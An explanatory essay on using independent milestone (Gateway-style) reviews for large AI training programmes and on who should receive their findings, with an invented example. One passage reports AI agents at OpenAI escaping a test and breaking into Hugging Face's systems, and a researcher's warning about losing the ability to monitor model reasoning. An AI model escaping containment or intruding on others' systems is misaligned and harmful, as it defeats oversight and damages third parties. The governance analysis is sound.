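# Independent assurance reviews of large AI training programmes at milestones

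## How a milestone review of a large programme works

A milestone review is an independent examination of a programme at a planned decision point, before the next stage begins. Reviewers from outside the programme read its documents, interview those who run it and those who depend on it, and report on whether it is ready to continue. At this decision point, called a stage gate, the programme may proceed, proceed on conditions, or stop. Governments use these reviews for programmes such as railways, defence equipment and computer systems, where the later stages cost far more than the early ones and every signed contract makes it harder to turn back.

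Training a large AI model somewhat resembles a public works programme. The developer commits money and computing power in big steps, and nobody can fully predict at the start what the finished system will be able to do. Whether a review designed for public works would suit AI training, and who should read the result, depends a good deal on what the reviewers do. The British version is a good example because its detailed instructions are published.

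The milestone review is called a Gateway review. Sir Peter Gershon's 1999 report on how British central government buys things advised ministers to create the Office of Government Commerce, which introduced the reviews soon after it was set up. That office no longer exists, and the reviews eventually passed to the Infrastructure and Projects Authority and then to the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which is part of the Treasury. NISTA published its current collection of guidance on 20 August 2026. Some documents in the collection still carry the older authority's name and remain in force. Northern Ireland and the Australian state of Victoria run close copies of the reviews, and their guidance covers a few details that NISTA's doesn't specify.

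Every programme under review has a named owner who is accountable for its success, called the Senior Responsible Owner in British practice, and someone else who manages it day to day. NISTA's *A Briefing Note for the SRO and Programme / Project Team* (2026) describes the owner as the reviewers' "primary client", although the review team formally works on behalf of the Accounting Officer, the official who answers to Parliament for the department's money. The owner gives the reviewers access to the programme, hears their findings first, and must then make sure someone acts on the recommendations. The next review team checks whether this has happened.

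### The six gates

The gates follow the stages of the business case, the document in which a department argues for its money. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes*, the classic business case has three versions. In the Strategic Outline Case, the department argues for change and narrows the options. In the Outline Business Case it chooses one of them, and in the Full Business Case it sets out the final commercial and financial terms after suppliers have bid. The Treasury wants departments to schedule reviews before its approvals, so that the officials who release the money have the findings when they decide.

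Reviewers hold the first review, Gate 0, once a department has a broad strategy but before anyone makes a public commitment. They ask whether expectations of the programme are realistic given its costs, risks, timetable and likely resources. Under the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Gate 0 Review*, departments repeat it at scheduled milestones, when the desired outcomes change, when sponsors begin to doubt the programme's effectiveness, when a new owner takes over, and at the end of the programme. Reviewers use Gate 0 to assess the whole programme and Gates 1 to 5 to assess the projects within it, which may be at different stages. A team can combine the two kinds in a single review, such as a "Gate 0/3".

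Gate 1 takes place when the Strategic Outline Case has been drafted but not yet approved. To decide whether the project is justified, reviewers check that it meets a need, that the department can afford it, and that a proper range of options was considered. Under NISTA's *Gate 1 review*, they also check that the project team considered a pilot before committing to a delivery approach or a long-term cost, and either included one in the plan or explained why not.

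By Gate 2 the team has chosen one option and fixed its scope in the Outline Business Case, but has made no commitments to suppliers. Reviewers now assess whether the delivery approach is sound: whether the project looks viable, offers value for money and is ready to invite bids. A large procurement may need more than one Gate 2. NISTA's *Gate 2 Review* lists, as one piece of evidence, that interviewees can explain how they weighed the options with an open mind, rather than fitting the analysis to a choice they had already made.

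Gate 3 takes place just before the large spending is committed, when an evaluation panel has recommended a bid but the contract is unsigned. Reviewers ask whether the investment decision is appropriate and whether client and supplier can both carry out the plan. They examine how the panel chose the supplier but do not reassess the choice itself. Under NISTA's *Gate 3 Review*, an IT project may hold one Gate 3 before a pilot and another before full implementation. Gate 3 is the closest equivalent in the British system to a review before a main AI training run.

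Gate 4 takes place after a product is finished and before it goes into use. For IT projects, NISTA's *Gate 4 Review* places it after all testing and before release. The reviewers check whether the product is robust, whether the organisation is ready for it, and whether there is a tested way to return to the old arrangements. They also assess how much risk any unresolved problems would pose to the project and the wider system.

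Gate 5 reviews are repeated and are not tied to a single major decision. Under NISTA's *Gate Review 5*, reviewers typically carry them out at handover, six to twelve months later, and finally shortly before the service contract ends. They assess whether the programme has delivered the benefits promised in the business case and what should happen next.

Software teams that build in short cycles do not fit this sequence neatly, but NISTA's *Guide on Assurance for Agile Delivery of Digital Services* (2026) still assigns gates to them. Gate 3 comes at the end of "alpha", the prototype phase. Gate 4 comes at the end of "beta", when real users have tried a working version. A live service has a Gate 4 or Gate 5 review.

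### One review from start to finish

A review begins with a form, which in the UK government is the Risk Potential Assessment (RPA). The programme owner's team rates, from very low to very high, how much damage the programme's failure would do politically and to the public, public money, the department's operations and other programmes that depend on it. The team then rates how complex the work is. It decides each overall rating by judgement rather than by formula, writes down its reasons, and uses a grid to classify the programme as low, medium or high risk. NISTA generally arranges the high-risk reviews itself and leaves the others to departments.

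Twelve to fourteen weeks before the review, an assurance lead from NISTA meets the programme's manager. They confirm the risk level and agree the scope, the length and the skills the reviewers will need. They meet this early mainly because NISTA asks for at least twelve weeks to find a suitable team, mostly from a pool of accredited civil servants. A programme that calls off its review may wait another twelve weeks. A typical team has three people, according to *The Gateway Journey*, the guidance from Northern Ireland's Department of Finance.

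The review team's leader chairs a planning meeting of about three hours, roughly two weeks before the review. NISTA's *A Briefing Note for the Review Team* has the reviewers talk first with the assurance lead alone. The owner then joins to describe the programme's progress and problems and to suggest areas for the team to examine. After the owner leaves, the reviewers and the programme's staff agree on the list of interviewees and documents. The owner therefore has a say in where the reviewers look, which helps when the owner is candid. The team also writes a code of conduct for itself, in which members usually promise not to attribute comments to the people who made them.

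Each gate has a workbook of questions and examples of good evidence. The reviewers then read the programme's documents and compare them with the workbook to decide what to probe further.

The review consists mainly of interviews over several days. NISTA agrees the length case by case, while Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance (DTF) allots four days, which it describes as intense. Reviewers keep to a high-level view and try to avoid detail. Their main technique is triangulation, which means comparing what people tell them with the documents and with their own professional experience. If the plan has a data centre working in March but the engineers all say June, that discrepancy is a finding. The promise of non-attribution matters because an engineer who contradicts the plan may work for the person who wrote it.

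At the end of each day, the reviewers discuss their emerging findings with the owner, who can clear up misunderstandings or supply missing documents. Nothing in the final report should come as a surprise. On the last day, the team presents a draft. The owner may correct facts and grammar, but NISTA makes the colour of the rating "non-negotiable". The final report follows within five working days. Northern Ireland's Department of Finance similarly allows owners to correct errors such as a wrong date or figure, but not to change the findings or recommendations. Owners in Victoria have up to seven days to point out factual errors.

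The report is short. The UK government's template (2021) suggests a summary of 500 words, or at most 1,000 for a complicated programme, and includes a line for the decision the report will inform. The team makes six to eight recommendations, each tied to a stated risk and classed as "Critical", "Essential" or "Recommended". A Critical recommendation needs immediate action, an Essential one needs action by a certain date or milestone, such as the signing of a contract, and a Recommended one should benefit the programme. In NISTA's worked example, a programme risks falling behind schedule because specialist posts are vacant, so the team recommends starting recruitment and classes this as Essential. The team lists problems beyond the programme's control, such as a regulation that Parliament has yet to debate, separately as "blockers" and suggests who might clear them. The report also has a box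 for the owner's comments and a section on what the programme does well.

The report then goes to the owner and a small group of officials. Reviewers can recommend that a programme stop, but the authority to stop it stays with the people who approve its funding.

### What the colours mean

The delivery rating, which NISTA now calls a Stage Gate Assessment, is one of three colours. NISTA's *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report* defines each colour by a belief about the programme and gives a matching course of action.

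A Green rating means that the programme appears highly likely to deliver on time, within budget and to the required quality, and that no major outstanding issues seem to threaten this. The programme is ready for the next stage.

An Amber rating means that success appears feasible but significant issues already need management's attention. These issues look resolvable and should not cause an overrun if the programme deals with them promptly. The programme can proceed on conditions that it must meet within an agreed time, and it must report to NISTA and the Treasury as it meets each one.

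A Red rating means that success appears unachievable. The programme has major issues that do not currently seem manageable or resolvable, and it may need a new schedule and budget or a reassessment of its viability. It should not enter the next phase until it has reduced those issues to an acceptable level of risk and its viability has been reconfirmed. A Red rating also triggers a report to the Accounting Officer and to senior officials in the Treasury and Cabinet Office. The programme's action plan must have a follow-up review, normally within eight to ten weeks and never later than twelve.

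Until April 2021 the scale also had intermediate levels. The current documents still occasionally mention "Amber/Red" and the rating's former name, Delivery Confidence Assessment, which can confuse new readers.

The review team chooses a colour using NISTA's indicators, which include schedule, cost, benefits, scope, governance, skills and dependencies on others. NISTA describes what Green, Amber and Red look like for each. Reviewers may score the indicators informally, but the overall rating "is not a calculation". The clarity of the programme's aims may weigh most early on, while the skills of its staff may matter more once delivery is under way. The team judges the programme as it stands, before anyone has acted on the recommendations, and extrapolates from its record and plans. A programme whose parts are each excellent can still score badly if those parts are poorly aligned. A Green programme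 can receive an urgent recommendation, since the colour does not follow mechanically from the classes of the recommendations.

All this makes the rating flexible but hard to check. Two competent teams could see the same evidence and choose different colours. Because reviewers do not have to record a score for each indicator, an outsider would have trouble finding where the teams' judgements differed.

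### Delivery, safety and audit

A Gateway rating is a judgement about whether a programme will deliver what was promised, by the agreed date and within the agreed budget. People often confuse this with a safety assessment or an audit, but a new bridge, for example, can pass any one of the three and fail the others. A delivery reviewer judges whether the bridge will open in May at the contract price. A safety assessor judges whether it will stand up in a gale with lorries on it, and usually expects the builder to argue this in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe for a stated use. An auditor checks whether the records show that the contractor followed a fixed standard, such as the procedure for inspecting welds.

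Owners are told at the planning meeting that NISTA's reviews are not audits, and each gate's workbook includes a warning that a review does not replace a full audit opinion on a body's risk management, control and governance. A Gateway team may rely on its professional judgement about a programme's chances even where there is no clear evidence either way, which an auditor could hardly do. However, its findings do not certify compliance.

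Safety is a minor part of the workbooks. At Gate 2, NISTA has reviewers confirm that construction projects comply with health and safety requirements and that IT projects comply with information security requirements. At Gate 4, they confirm that all the necessary testing is complete. At both gates, the reviewers check that someone else has done the safety work rather than repeating it themselves.

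The gap is clearest in the meaning of "risk". The UK government's form covers the impact "should the initiative fail to deliver its objectives to time, cost or quality", and the report template likewise has a space for harm to citizens if the programme fails to deliver. Most people who want outside review of AI training worry instead that a programme will succeed, and produce a model that does everything its developer hoped for but can also help a stranger make a weapon, break into a hospital's network, or act against its operators' instructions. A programme that delivered such a model on time, within budget and to specification would be rated Green.

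An owner could partly bring safety into a delivery review by writing a safety threshold into the approved business case, because reviewers judge delivery against the quality requirements in that document. The review team would then have to say how likely the programme was to meet the threshold, but someone else would have to judge whether it was strict enough and whether the planned tests could detect a breach. Delivery also affects safety indirectly, because managers of a late programme will be tempted to make up time by cutting testing. A delivery review of an AI programme would therefore be of some use to people who care mainly about safety, though it would not establish whether the system was safe.

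### How an AI training programme runs

An AI training programme begins with approval and a budget. The developer buys or rents thousands of specialised chips, gathers data, and makes small trial runs to forecast how a large model will turn out. The next stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text and other material. After every batch, the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce its errors slightly. This can occupy a whole computing cluster for weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test while training continues. The stage after that is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as proving a theorem or repairing a program. A person or an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts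 the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can gain new abilities at this stage too.

The developer's own staff usually use the model before its public release, often to write the software for its successor. The developer then releases it either as a service that it can still withdraw or as a file of parameters that anybody can download and keep. These phases overlap, and one pretrained model may go through several rounds of reinforcement learning, which is partly why some proposals would place reviews at set amounts of computing instead. Buying the chips resembles Gate 3 in the British Gateway sequence, and release resembles Gate 4. Internal use has no counterpart, because the sequence assumes that a system does no real work until it has passed Gate 4, whereas a developer may have been using an AI model internally for months by then.

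### An invented example

Larkfield is a fictional programme, and every name, number and finding in this example is invented. A government research agency is building a national language model for hospitals and universities, at a whole-life cost of £1.4 billion. That is above the £1 billion threshold at which the Treasury considers a programme for the Government Major Projects Portfolio, a list of the largest and most complex programmes. The agency held a Gate 3 review before it signed the contract for the chips, and has since completed a pilot run on one eighth of the machine. The programme's owner, a director at the agency, is now booking a second Gate 3 review before the main pretraining run, which is scheduled to use the whole machine for 84 days.

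| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 weeks before | Assessment meeting. The programme counts as high risk. NISTA agrees to a four-day review and looks for a reviewer who has run a large computing cluster. |
| 2 weeks before | Planning meeting. The reviewers ask for the Full Business Case, the pilot's logs, the register of data licences and the plan for testing the model. |
| Review week | Twenty-one interviews from Monday to Thursday, with a talk with the owner each evening. Draft and rating on Thursday afternoon. |
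| 1 week after | Final report. |
| 3 weeks after | The programme board and Treasury officials decide. |
| 4 weeks after | Planned start of the main run. |

The reviewers' biggest finding is that breakdowns may make the run too long for the time available. The run needs 70 days of productive computing. The business case assumes that faults and restarts will waste 6 per cent of the time, so the run should take 70 ÷ 0.94, or about 74.5 days, which leaves more than nine days to spare. The pilot wasted 19 per cent. At that rate the run would take 70 ÷ 0.81, or about 86 days, and would no longer fit. The engineers attribute some of the faults to early problems that should pass. They may be right, but the full machine has eight times as many parts that could fail. The reviewers recommend a further trial on half the machine before the main run, and class this recommendation as Critical.

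They also find that publishers have yet to sign licences for 30 per cent of the planned training text. Engineers have no dependable way to remove a text from a trained model short of training again, so the programme should secure the licences or drop the material before the run starts. That recommendation is rated Essential. The last recommendation, also Essential, concerns the team that will test the model for dangerous abilities. Only two of its five posts are filled, and nobody has the authority to pause the run if a checkpoint test gives an alarming result. The agency should fill the posts and give a named person that authority before the first checkpoint test, on day 30.

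The draft put the pilot's wasted time at 21 per cent. The owner shows that two points of this came from a planned upgrade that will not recur, and the reviewers correct the figure. The owner then argues for a Green rating, saying that an overrun of two or three days is trivial. The reviewers keep the rating at Amber because the issues are significant but look fixable. If the pilot had wasted 40 per cent of its time, the run would have needed about 117 days, no adjustment to the plan could have absorbed that, and the rating would probably have been Red.

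The board and the Treasury let Larkfield proceed on conditions and delay the start by five weeks to make room for the trial. Waste falls to 9 per cent in the trial on half the machine, so the main run should take about 77 days. Two publishers refuse to sign, and the programme drops their text. The agency names an official who can pause the run, fills two of the three empty posts, and reports all this to NISTA and the Treasury. They accept a date for filling the third post, and the main run begins.

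The reviewers treated those empty posts as a threat to the schedule, because an understaffed testing team might delay the release. None of them asked how dangerous the model could become during the run, or whether five testers could tell. A safety assessor with the same papers might have ignored the publishers and held the run until all five testers had started work.

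## The case for giving findings only to the programme's owner

Governments that use Gateway reviews generally describe them as advice to the person running the programme. New Zealand has taken this idea furthest. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *About Gateway reviews*, part of a 2016 study, a review there neither passes nor fails a project, which can carry on even after reviewers find serious problems. The owner, known in New Zealand as the project sponsor, decides whether to follow the recommendations and stays accountable for the outcome. If the report is advice to one person, it seems natural for that person to receive it and decide who else needs to see it.

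The main reason people give for this arrangement is that it encourages candour. Reviewers have a few days and cannot search servers or compel anyone to talk, so they depend on what people choose to tell them. An engineer who would contradict the plan if promised anonymity may keep quiet if she thinks her remark could end up in a newspaper, even without her name. Victoria's DTF tells interviewees that they can speak their minds because the discussions are confidential and non-attributable.

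Advocates of private reporting also expect owners to act faster on criticism that they don't have to defend themselves against. An owner who is the only reader of a finding that the testing team is not ready can start hiring right away. But if a minister, a rival department and a journalist have all read it, the owner has to answer them first, and the easiest answer is that the team is nearly ready. After saying so in public, the owner will find it awkward to delay the programme.

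They also worry that owners who fear a review will avoid it or try to control what the reviewers see. The British process gives owners plenty of opportunity to do this, because under NISTA's *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews*, the programme's own staff book the interviews, brief the interviewees and assemble the documents. NISTA warns them not to withhold papers and calls the review a partnership between the owner and the reviewers, but a three-person team would struggle to notice a missing document or a well-rehearsed interviewee. An owner who expects the review to help has little reason to withhold documents or coach staff.

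### Who receives a Gateway report

Every government described here keeps at least one copy of the report besides the owner's, and three have a rule for telling someone more senior when a review goes badly.

| Government | Who receives the final report | What happens after a bad rating |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand (2016) | The owner. The Gateway unit keeps a copy for staff who work directly on the reviews. | After a Red or Amber/Red rating, the agency's chief executive and the officials who monitor the project learn that it is at risk. |
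| Western Australia | The owner and the Gateway unit. | After a Red or Amber/Red rating, or any red recommendation, the head of the agency must inform the minister. |
| United Kingdom | The owner and NISTA, which may pass it to the Treasury and parts of the Cabinet Office. The next review team also receives it. | After a Red rating, the Accounting Officer and officials in the Treasury and Cabinet Office hear of it. |
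| Victoria | The owner, the Gateway Unit and the DTF analysts who follow the state's high-value and high-risk projects. | The analysts receive every report, whatever its rating. |

New Zealand's rules kept reports the most private. The Gateway unit belonged to the Treasury, but the rest of the Treasury could read a report only if the sponsor chose to share it. The Office of the Auditor-General found that most sponsors shared their reports within their agencies, and some shared them more widely. This suggests that many owners are less afraid of other readers than the candour argument assumes, although they might have felt differently if they had been required to share.

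The New Zealand Treasury began escalating bad ratings in 2014, and by the time of the 2016 study it had escalated 8 of 77 reviews. Escalation was meant to get the sponsor more help and closer monitoring, and the rule required only that the right people learn of the danger. A chief executive could therefore find out that a project was failing without reading what the engineers had told the reviewers.

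Western Australia has a lower threshold. The Government of Western Australia's *The Gateway Review* requires the head of an agency to inform the minister if any recommendation is red, which means critical and urgent. An amber recommendation is critical but can wait until before the next key decision. A reviewer who thinks a minister's involvement would do more harm than good can therefore prevent it by rating a problem amber instead of red. Reviewers face the same temptation wherever a particular colour triggers a report to someone more senior, which is an argument for Victoria's simpler rule that the treasury's analysts see everything.

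Owners in Western Australia must also give the Gateway unit a plan within two weeks for dealing with each red recommendation. The unit follows up and reports overdue high-risk items to a steering committee, so an owner may keep the report private but cannot ignore its most urgent advice unnoticed.

British reports can reach people outside the distribution list because they are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can request one, and NISTA tells owners this in advance. If NISTA releases a report, it removes the reviewers' names. British interviewees usually have a promise that nobody will attribute their comments to them, but the comments could still appear in newspapers.

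### A private report on an AI developer

In March 2026, an employee of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI systems, spent three weeks on an assessment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents. METR gave its full report only to Anthropic, and the public received only an outline of the results.

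This resembles the New Zealand arrangement but is more private. A New Zealand sponsor works for the government, the Gateway unit's copy also stays within government, and escalation gives a public official outside the project a chance to intervene. When a company is the only recipient, no official holds a copy and no rating triggers a call to anyone. The assessors know what they found, but they are there at the company's invitation.

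There is still a good argument for starting with private reports. A government department with a major programme has to plan for reviews, but a company has mostly been free to decide whether to let assessors in. Charnock and colleagues report that developers may worry that an assessment will uncover misconduct that damages their reputation or exposes them to lawsuits. A promise of privacy removes much of that worry. If the alternative in early 2026 was no assessment, a private report was clearly better, because the company could at least fix the problems the assessor found.

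That argument weakens once companies have committed to letting outsiders in, as the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI did in September 2026. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure (nothing, only a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report) and recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to be open about their methods, their findings and the access they received.

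Evaluators rely on staff who will talk to them, so they would have a strong reason to oppose publication if they expected it to silence those staff. Their support for openness therefore counts somewhat against the candour argument, though not conclusively, because published reports also build evaluators' reputations. CNBC (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that there are no standards for how embedded evaluators should report what they find.

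### British disputes over disclosure

British officials have used the candour argument to resist requests for disclosure since 2005. In the best-known dispute, which began around the time the Freedom of Information Act took effect, two people asked for the results of early Gateway reviews of the government's national identity card plan. The Office of Government Commerce, which then ran the reviews, refused. It argued that interviewees would become guarded if they expected publication and that reviewers would write blander reports as a result. It also relied on an exemption for public bodies that examine how well other public bodies use their resources.

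The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, ordered disclosure. The Information Tribunal agreed in May 2007, because it was not persuaded that officials would stop speaking frankly and it gave weight to the public's interest in an expensive and contested scheme. The government appealed to the High Court, which set the tribunal's decision aside in April 2008 because the tribunal had relied on the opinion of a House of Commons committee that wanted Gateway reviews published. The judge held that this breached parliamentary privilege, which restricts how courts and tribunals can use proceedings in Parliament. People sometimes cite the judgment as a victory for confidentiality, though that was not the ground for the decision. The judge sent the case to a new tribunal, which also ordered disclosure, in February 2009. The Office of Government Commerce published the reports the following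 month, more than four years after the requests.

The next long dispute concerned Universal Credit, a benefit that replaced six older ones and fell years behind schedule. In 2012 a journalist, Tony Collins, asked the Department for Work and Pensions for a copy of an independent review of the programme. John Slater asked for three other documents: its list of risks, its list of problems and its schedule of milestones. The department replied that staff would write less openly about risks if they expected outsiders to read their work, and that hostile press coverage would distract managers from fixing the problems. In March 2014 a tribunal rejected these arguments and ordered the department to release all four documents. The department appealed, and the papers did not come out until 2016.

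In December 2017 the House of Commons passed a motion requiring the Department for Work and Pensions to give its reviews of Universal Credit since 2012 to the Work and Pensions Committee. This put the reviews before the MPs responsible for scrutinising the department, without requiring ministers to publish them.

Ministers were firmer over HS2, a planned high-speed railway between London and the north of England whose costs later rose far beyond the original budget. In June 2013 the Information Commissioner ordered the release of a 2011 review of the project because he thought the public's interest in such a large and disputed scheme outweighed the risk to candour. In January 2014 the transport secretary, Patrick McLoughlin, overrode him with a ministerial veto, arguing that officials needed to be able to assess large projects frankly and in private. MPs voted on the principle of the railway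 that April without seeing the review. The following year the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Prince Charles's letters to ministers, that ministers could not use the veto to withhold environmental information, the category under which the HS2 request fell.

The tribunals in the first two cases had to predict how people would behave. Officials with experience of reviews told them that people would be less candid, but the tribunals did not find this convincing enough to outweigh the public interest. Those were legal judgements about particular documents, most of them years old by the time anyone outside government could read them. An engineer may not mind her comments appearing after she has changed jobs and the programme has been cancelled, but she might mind a great deal if they appeared the next week. The identity-card case therefore has little bearing on a rule of immediate publication,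 which some people want for AI.

Nobody appears to have measured whether Gateway reports became blander after these releases, and it would be hard to do well. A mild report might mean that the interviewees held back or that the programme was in good health, and a reader could not tell which from the text. The government also changed the rating scale over the years, so comparing the number of Reds before and after 2009 would mislead. But NISTA receives a copy of every review it arranges, and it could ask experienced readers to score a sample of old and new reports for frankness without telling them the dates. Until someone tries this, a confident claim in either direction is a guess. The British experience does at least show that the risk of disclosure has not stopped the reviews. Reviewers have worked for years under a law that may expose their reports, and departments still hold reviews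 and interviewees still turn up.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 concerned a more immediate danger to people who talk to outside reviewers. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped to investigate an incident in July in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company.

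The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what happened before the dismissals. On 1 September the technology news site The Information published a story about a new technique in OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the METR investigation as a contractor, as their suspect. The investigators found that some of the researchers had messaged Greenblatt on Signal and set the messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny ever sharing such information outside the company.

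Balesni and Korbak both say OpenAI gave their contact with outside evaluators as a reason for dismissing them. Balesni says a manager told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to safety organisations. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and adds that talking to METR was his job. Korbak believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its models think. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes something similar. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email, to which she had kept access from earlier work. The company has since said it had no problem with the access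 itself.

OpenAI rejects their account. In a statement quoted in full by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It also said that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

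An outsider cannot settle who is right. OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not disclosed the specific reasons for the firings. Companies often have good grounds for keeping personnel matters private, and a firm that suspects a leak of its most valuable designs will investigate it. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. METR declined to comment.

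The dispute can affect other staff whichever side is right. Balesni told his followers on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. These are second-hand reports from people in dispute with the company, and no one has surveyed OpenAI's staff. But the worry is understandable, because an employee who has seen a colleague lose his job after working closely with outside evaluators, and doesn't know which rule the colleague broke, would have to be unusually brave to volunteer much to the next evaluator.

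### Protection from the public or from the employer

Private reporting would have made little difference to Korbak and Balesni. Their employer, OpenAI, had chosen Korbak to deal with METR and knew he was talking to METR's staff. A rule that only OpenAI could see METR's findings would have kept them from the public, but nothing the public did caused the two employees to lose their jobs.

Ordinary Gateway reviews have the same weakness. Reviewers promise not to attribute comments, but NISTA has them list the interviewees and their roles in the report, and their daily talks with the owner can reveal who said what even sooner. If the owner hears on Tuesday evening that the testing plan is unrealistic, and reviewers interviewed only one tester that day, the owner can probably tell who said it. At the invented Larkfield, which had only two testers in post, the owner could have guessed who had complained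 about the vacancies without seeing the interview schedule.

Private reporting works much better for an owner. Owners speak to reviewers too, and a private report shields them from ministers, journalists and the officials who control their budget, all of whom they have reason to fear. An owner who can admit to a reviewer that the schedule is hopeless may get useful advice on it. But the admission helps the programme only if the owner wants to fix the schedule, and people usually ask for outside reviews because they aren't certain that the owner does.

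So the candour argument supports private reporting mainly because it encourages owners to talk. It gives their staff much less reason to speak openly, since they often have most to fear from the owner, who always receives the report. This matters a good deal on an AI programme, where the people most likely to know that a test was rushed or an alarm ignored usually work several levels below the owner.

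Publication can also make an employer more dangerous to staff who speak to reviewers. A company has much more reason to look for the source of a criticism if it appears in the press than if nobody outside has read it. OpenAI began its investigation after a published story, and its managers had worried during METR's inquiry about outsiders seeing the company's intellectual property. If companies could be sure that reviewers would disclose nothing outside the company, some of them might let their staff talk more freely. This is a reasonable defence of private reporting, but it makes employees' safety depend on how their employer chooses to react.

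Reviewers could protect interviewees more directly by waiting until several people have raised a problem before mentioning it to the owner, and by leaving the list of interviewees out of the owner's copy. The company could also say in writing what its staff may discuss. Korbak wants clear rules of this kind for dealing with auditors. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2026, when it agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's. It told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model designs. An employee who knows those categories can answer a question about a failed test without wondering whether the answer will count as a leak, even if METR later publishes what it learned.

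## The case for reporting to someone who can stop the programme

Private reporting leaves the owner to decide what to do about the findings. An owner who has promised ministers a launch date may read that the testing team isn't ready and launch anyway. Critics of private reporting say that such a review isn't a gate, because it doesn't give anyone the power to refuse to let the programme through. They want the findings to go to whoever grants the next tranche of money or authority, before that person decides.

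British practice partly follows this approach. The Treasury prefers to have the findings before it approves spending, and a Red rating brings in officials above the owner. But the owner remains the reviewers' main client, and some British programmes have continued despite serious warnings. NASA, the US Department of Energy and the Norwegian government link the review more directly to the decision to proceed, and all three have done so long enough to have a track record.

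### NASA's Key Decision Points

NASA divides a spaceflight project into phases lettered A to F, and the project needs permission at a Key Decision Point to enter each one. The official who gives or refuses permission is called the Decision Authority. Under the rules of NASA, this is the agency's Associate Administrator for the biggest projects, which typically cost more than $2 billion, and the head of a mission directorate for the others. (A mission directorate is one of NASA's main divisions, such as the one for science.)

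| Decision | Review beforehand | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mission concept | Developing the concept and making rough estimates of its cost |
| B | Requirements and overall design | Preliminary design |
| C | Preliminary design | Final design and construction, against a fixed budget and timetable |
| D | Detailed design, and readiness to assemble the parts | Assembly and testing |
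| E | Readiness to operate, then readiness to fly | Launch and operation |
| F | Decommissioning plan | Shutting the mission down |

A Standing Review Board of experts from inside and outside NASA conducts the main reviews before decisions B to E. Its core members normally stay with a project throughout, so in year six they can remember what the manager told them in year two, but a British Gateway team usually has to learn about a programme from its papers.

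NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023) identifies the board's explicit customers as the Convening Authorities, the senior officials who set up the board and approve its members. They include the Decision Authority. The project is only an "implicit customer".

The board can read the project's files from 100 days before its formal visit. It receives updated figures 60 days before the visit and final ones 20 days before. Between 30 and 90 days before the visit, the project manager, the board's chair and the director of the NASA centre in charge judge whether the project is ready for review. If they disagree, the Decision Authority decides. During the visit, the project's leaders present their work and the board questions them. Each member then writes a separate report.

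The chair sends the Convening Authorities a one-page summary of the preliminary findings within 24 to 48 hours of the visit, with a courtesy copy to the project manager. The chair and the manager later brief NASA's management councils, and the Decision Authority decides whether the project may proceed and on what terms. The officials responsible for supporting the project sign a Decision Memorandum, which records the project's budget and timetable and how far the manager may depart from them without asking again.

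The board can recommend that a project wait, but it has no veto and can't give the project orders. It has influence because the person who can give those orders listens to its advice.

Decision C matters most because it is when NASA sets the project's cost and schedule baseline. For projects of $250 million or more, the baseline is also a commitment to Congress. If development costs later grow by more than 30 per cent, NASA has to set a new baseline, and the project can't keep spending beyond a set period unless Congress reauthorises it. An agency official therefore decides whether a project continues at the ordinary gates, and Congress decides only after a large overrun.

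### The Energy Department's Critical Decisions

The US Department of Energy builds particle accelerators, plants that process uranium for nuclear weapons, and other facilities that few people have built before. It makes five Critical Decisions, numbered 0 to 4, on each large project. The deputy secretary, the department's second most senior official, makes these decisions for the most expensive projects, with advice from a board of other senior officials.

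At Critical Decision 0, the department accepts that it needs something, such as a brighter source of X-rays, without deciding what to build. This releases money for a conceptual design. At Critical Decision 1, it chooses an option and a rough cost range, and releases money for the preliminary design. Critical Decision 2 fixes the scope, cost and completion date, after which the department can ask Congress for construction money. Critical Decision 3 lets the project spend that money, and Critical Decision 4 accepts the finished facility and allows work there to begin.

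The most thorough review comes before Critical Decision 2. An office that manages none of the department's projects brings in outside experts to check whether the scope, cost and schedule are believable. It also gets an independent cost estimate to compare with the project's own. The largest projects have another external review before construction.

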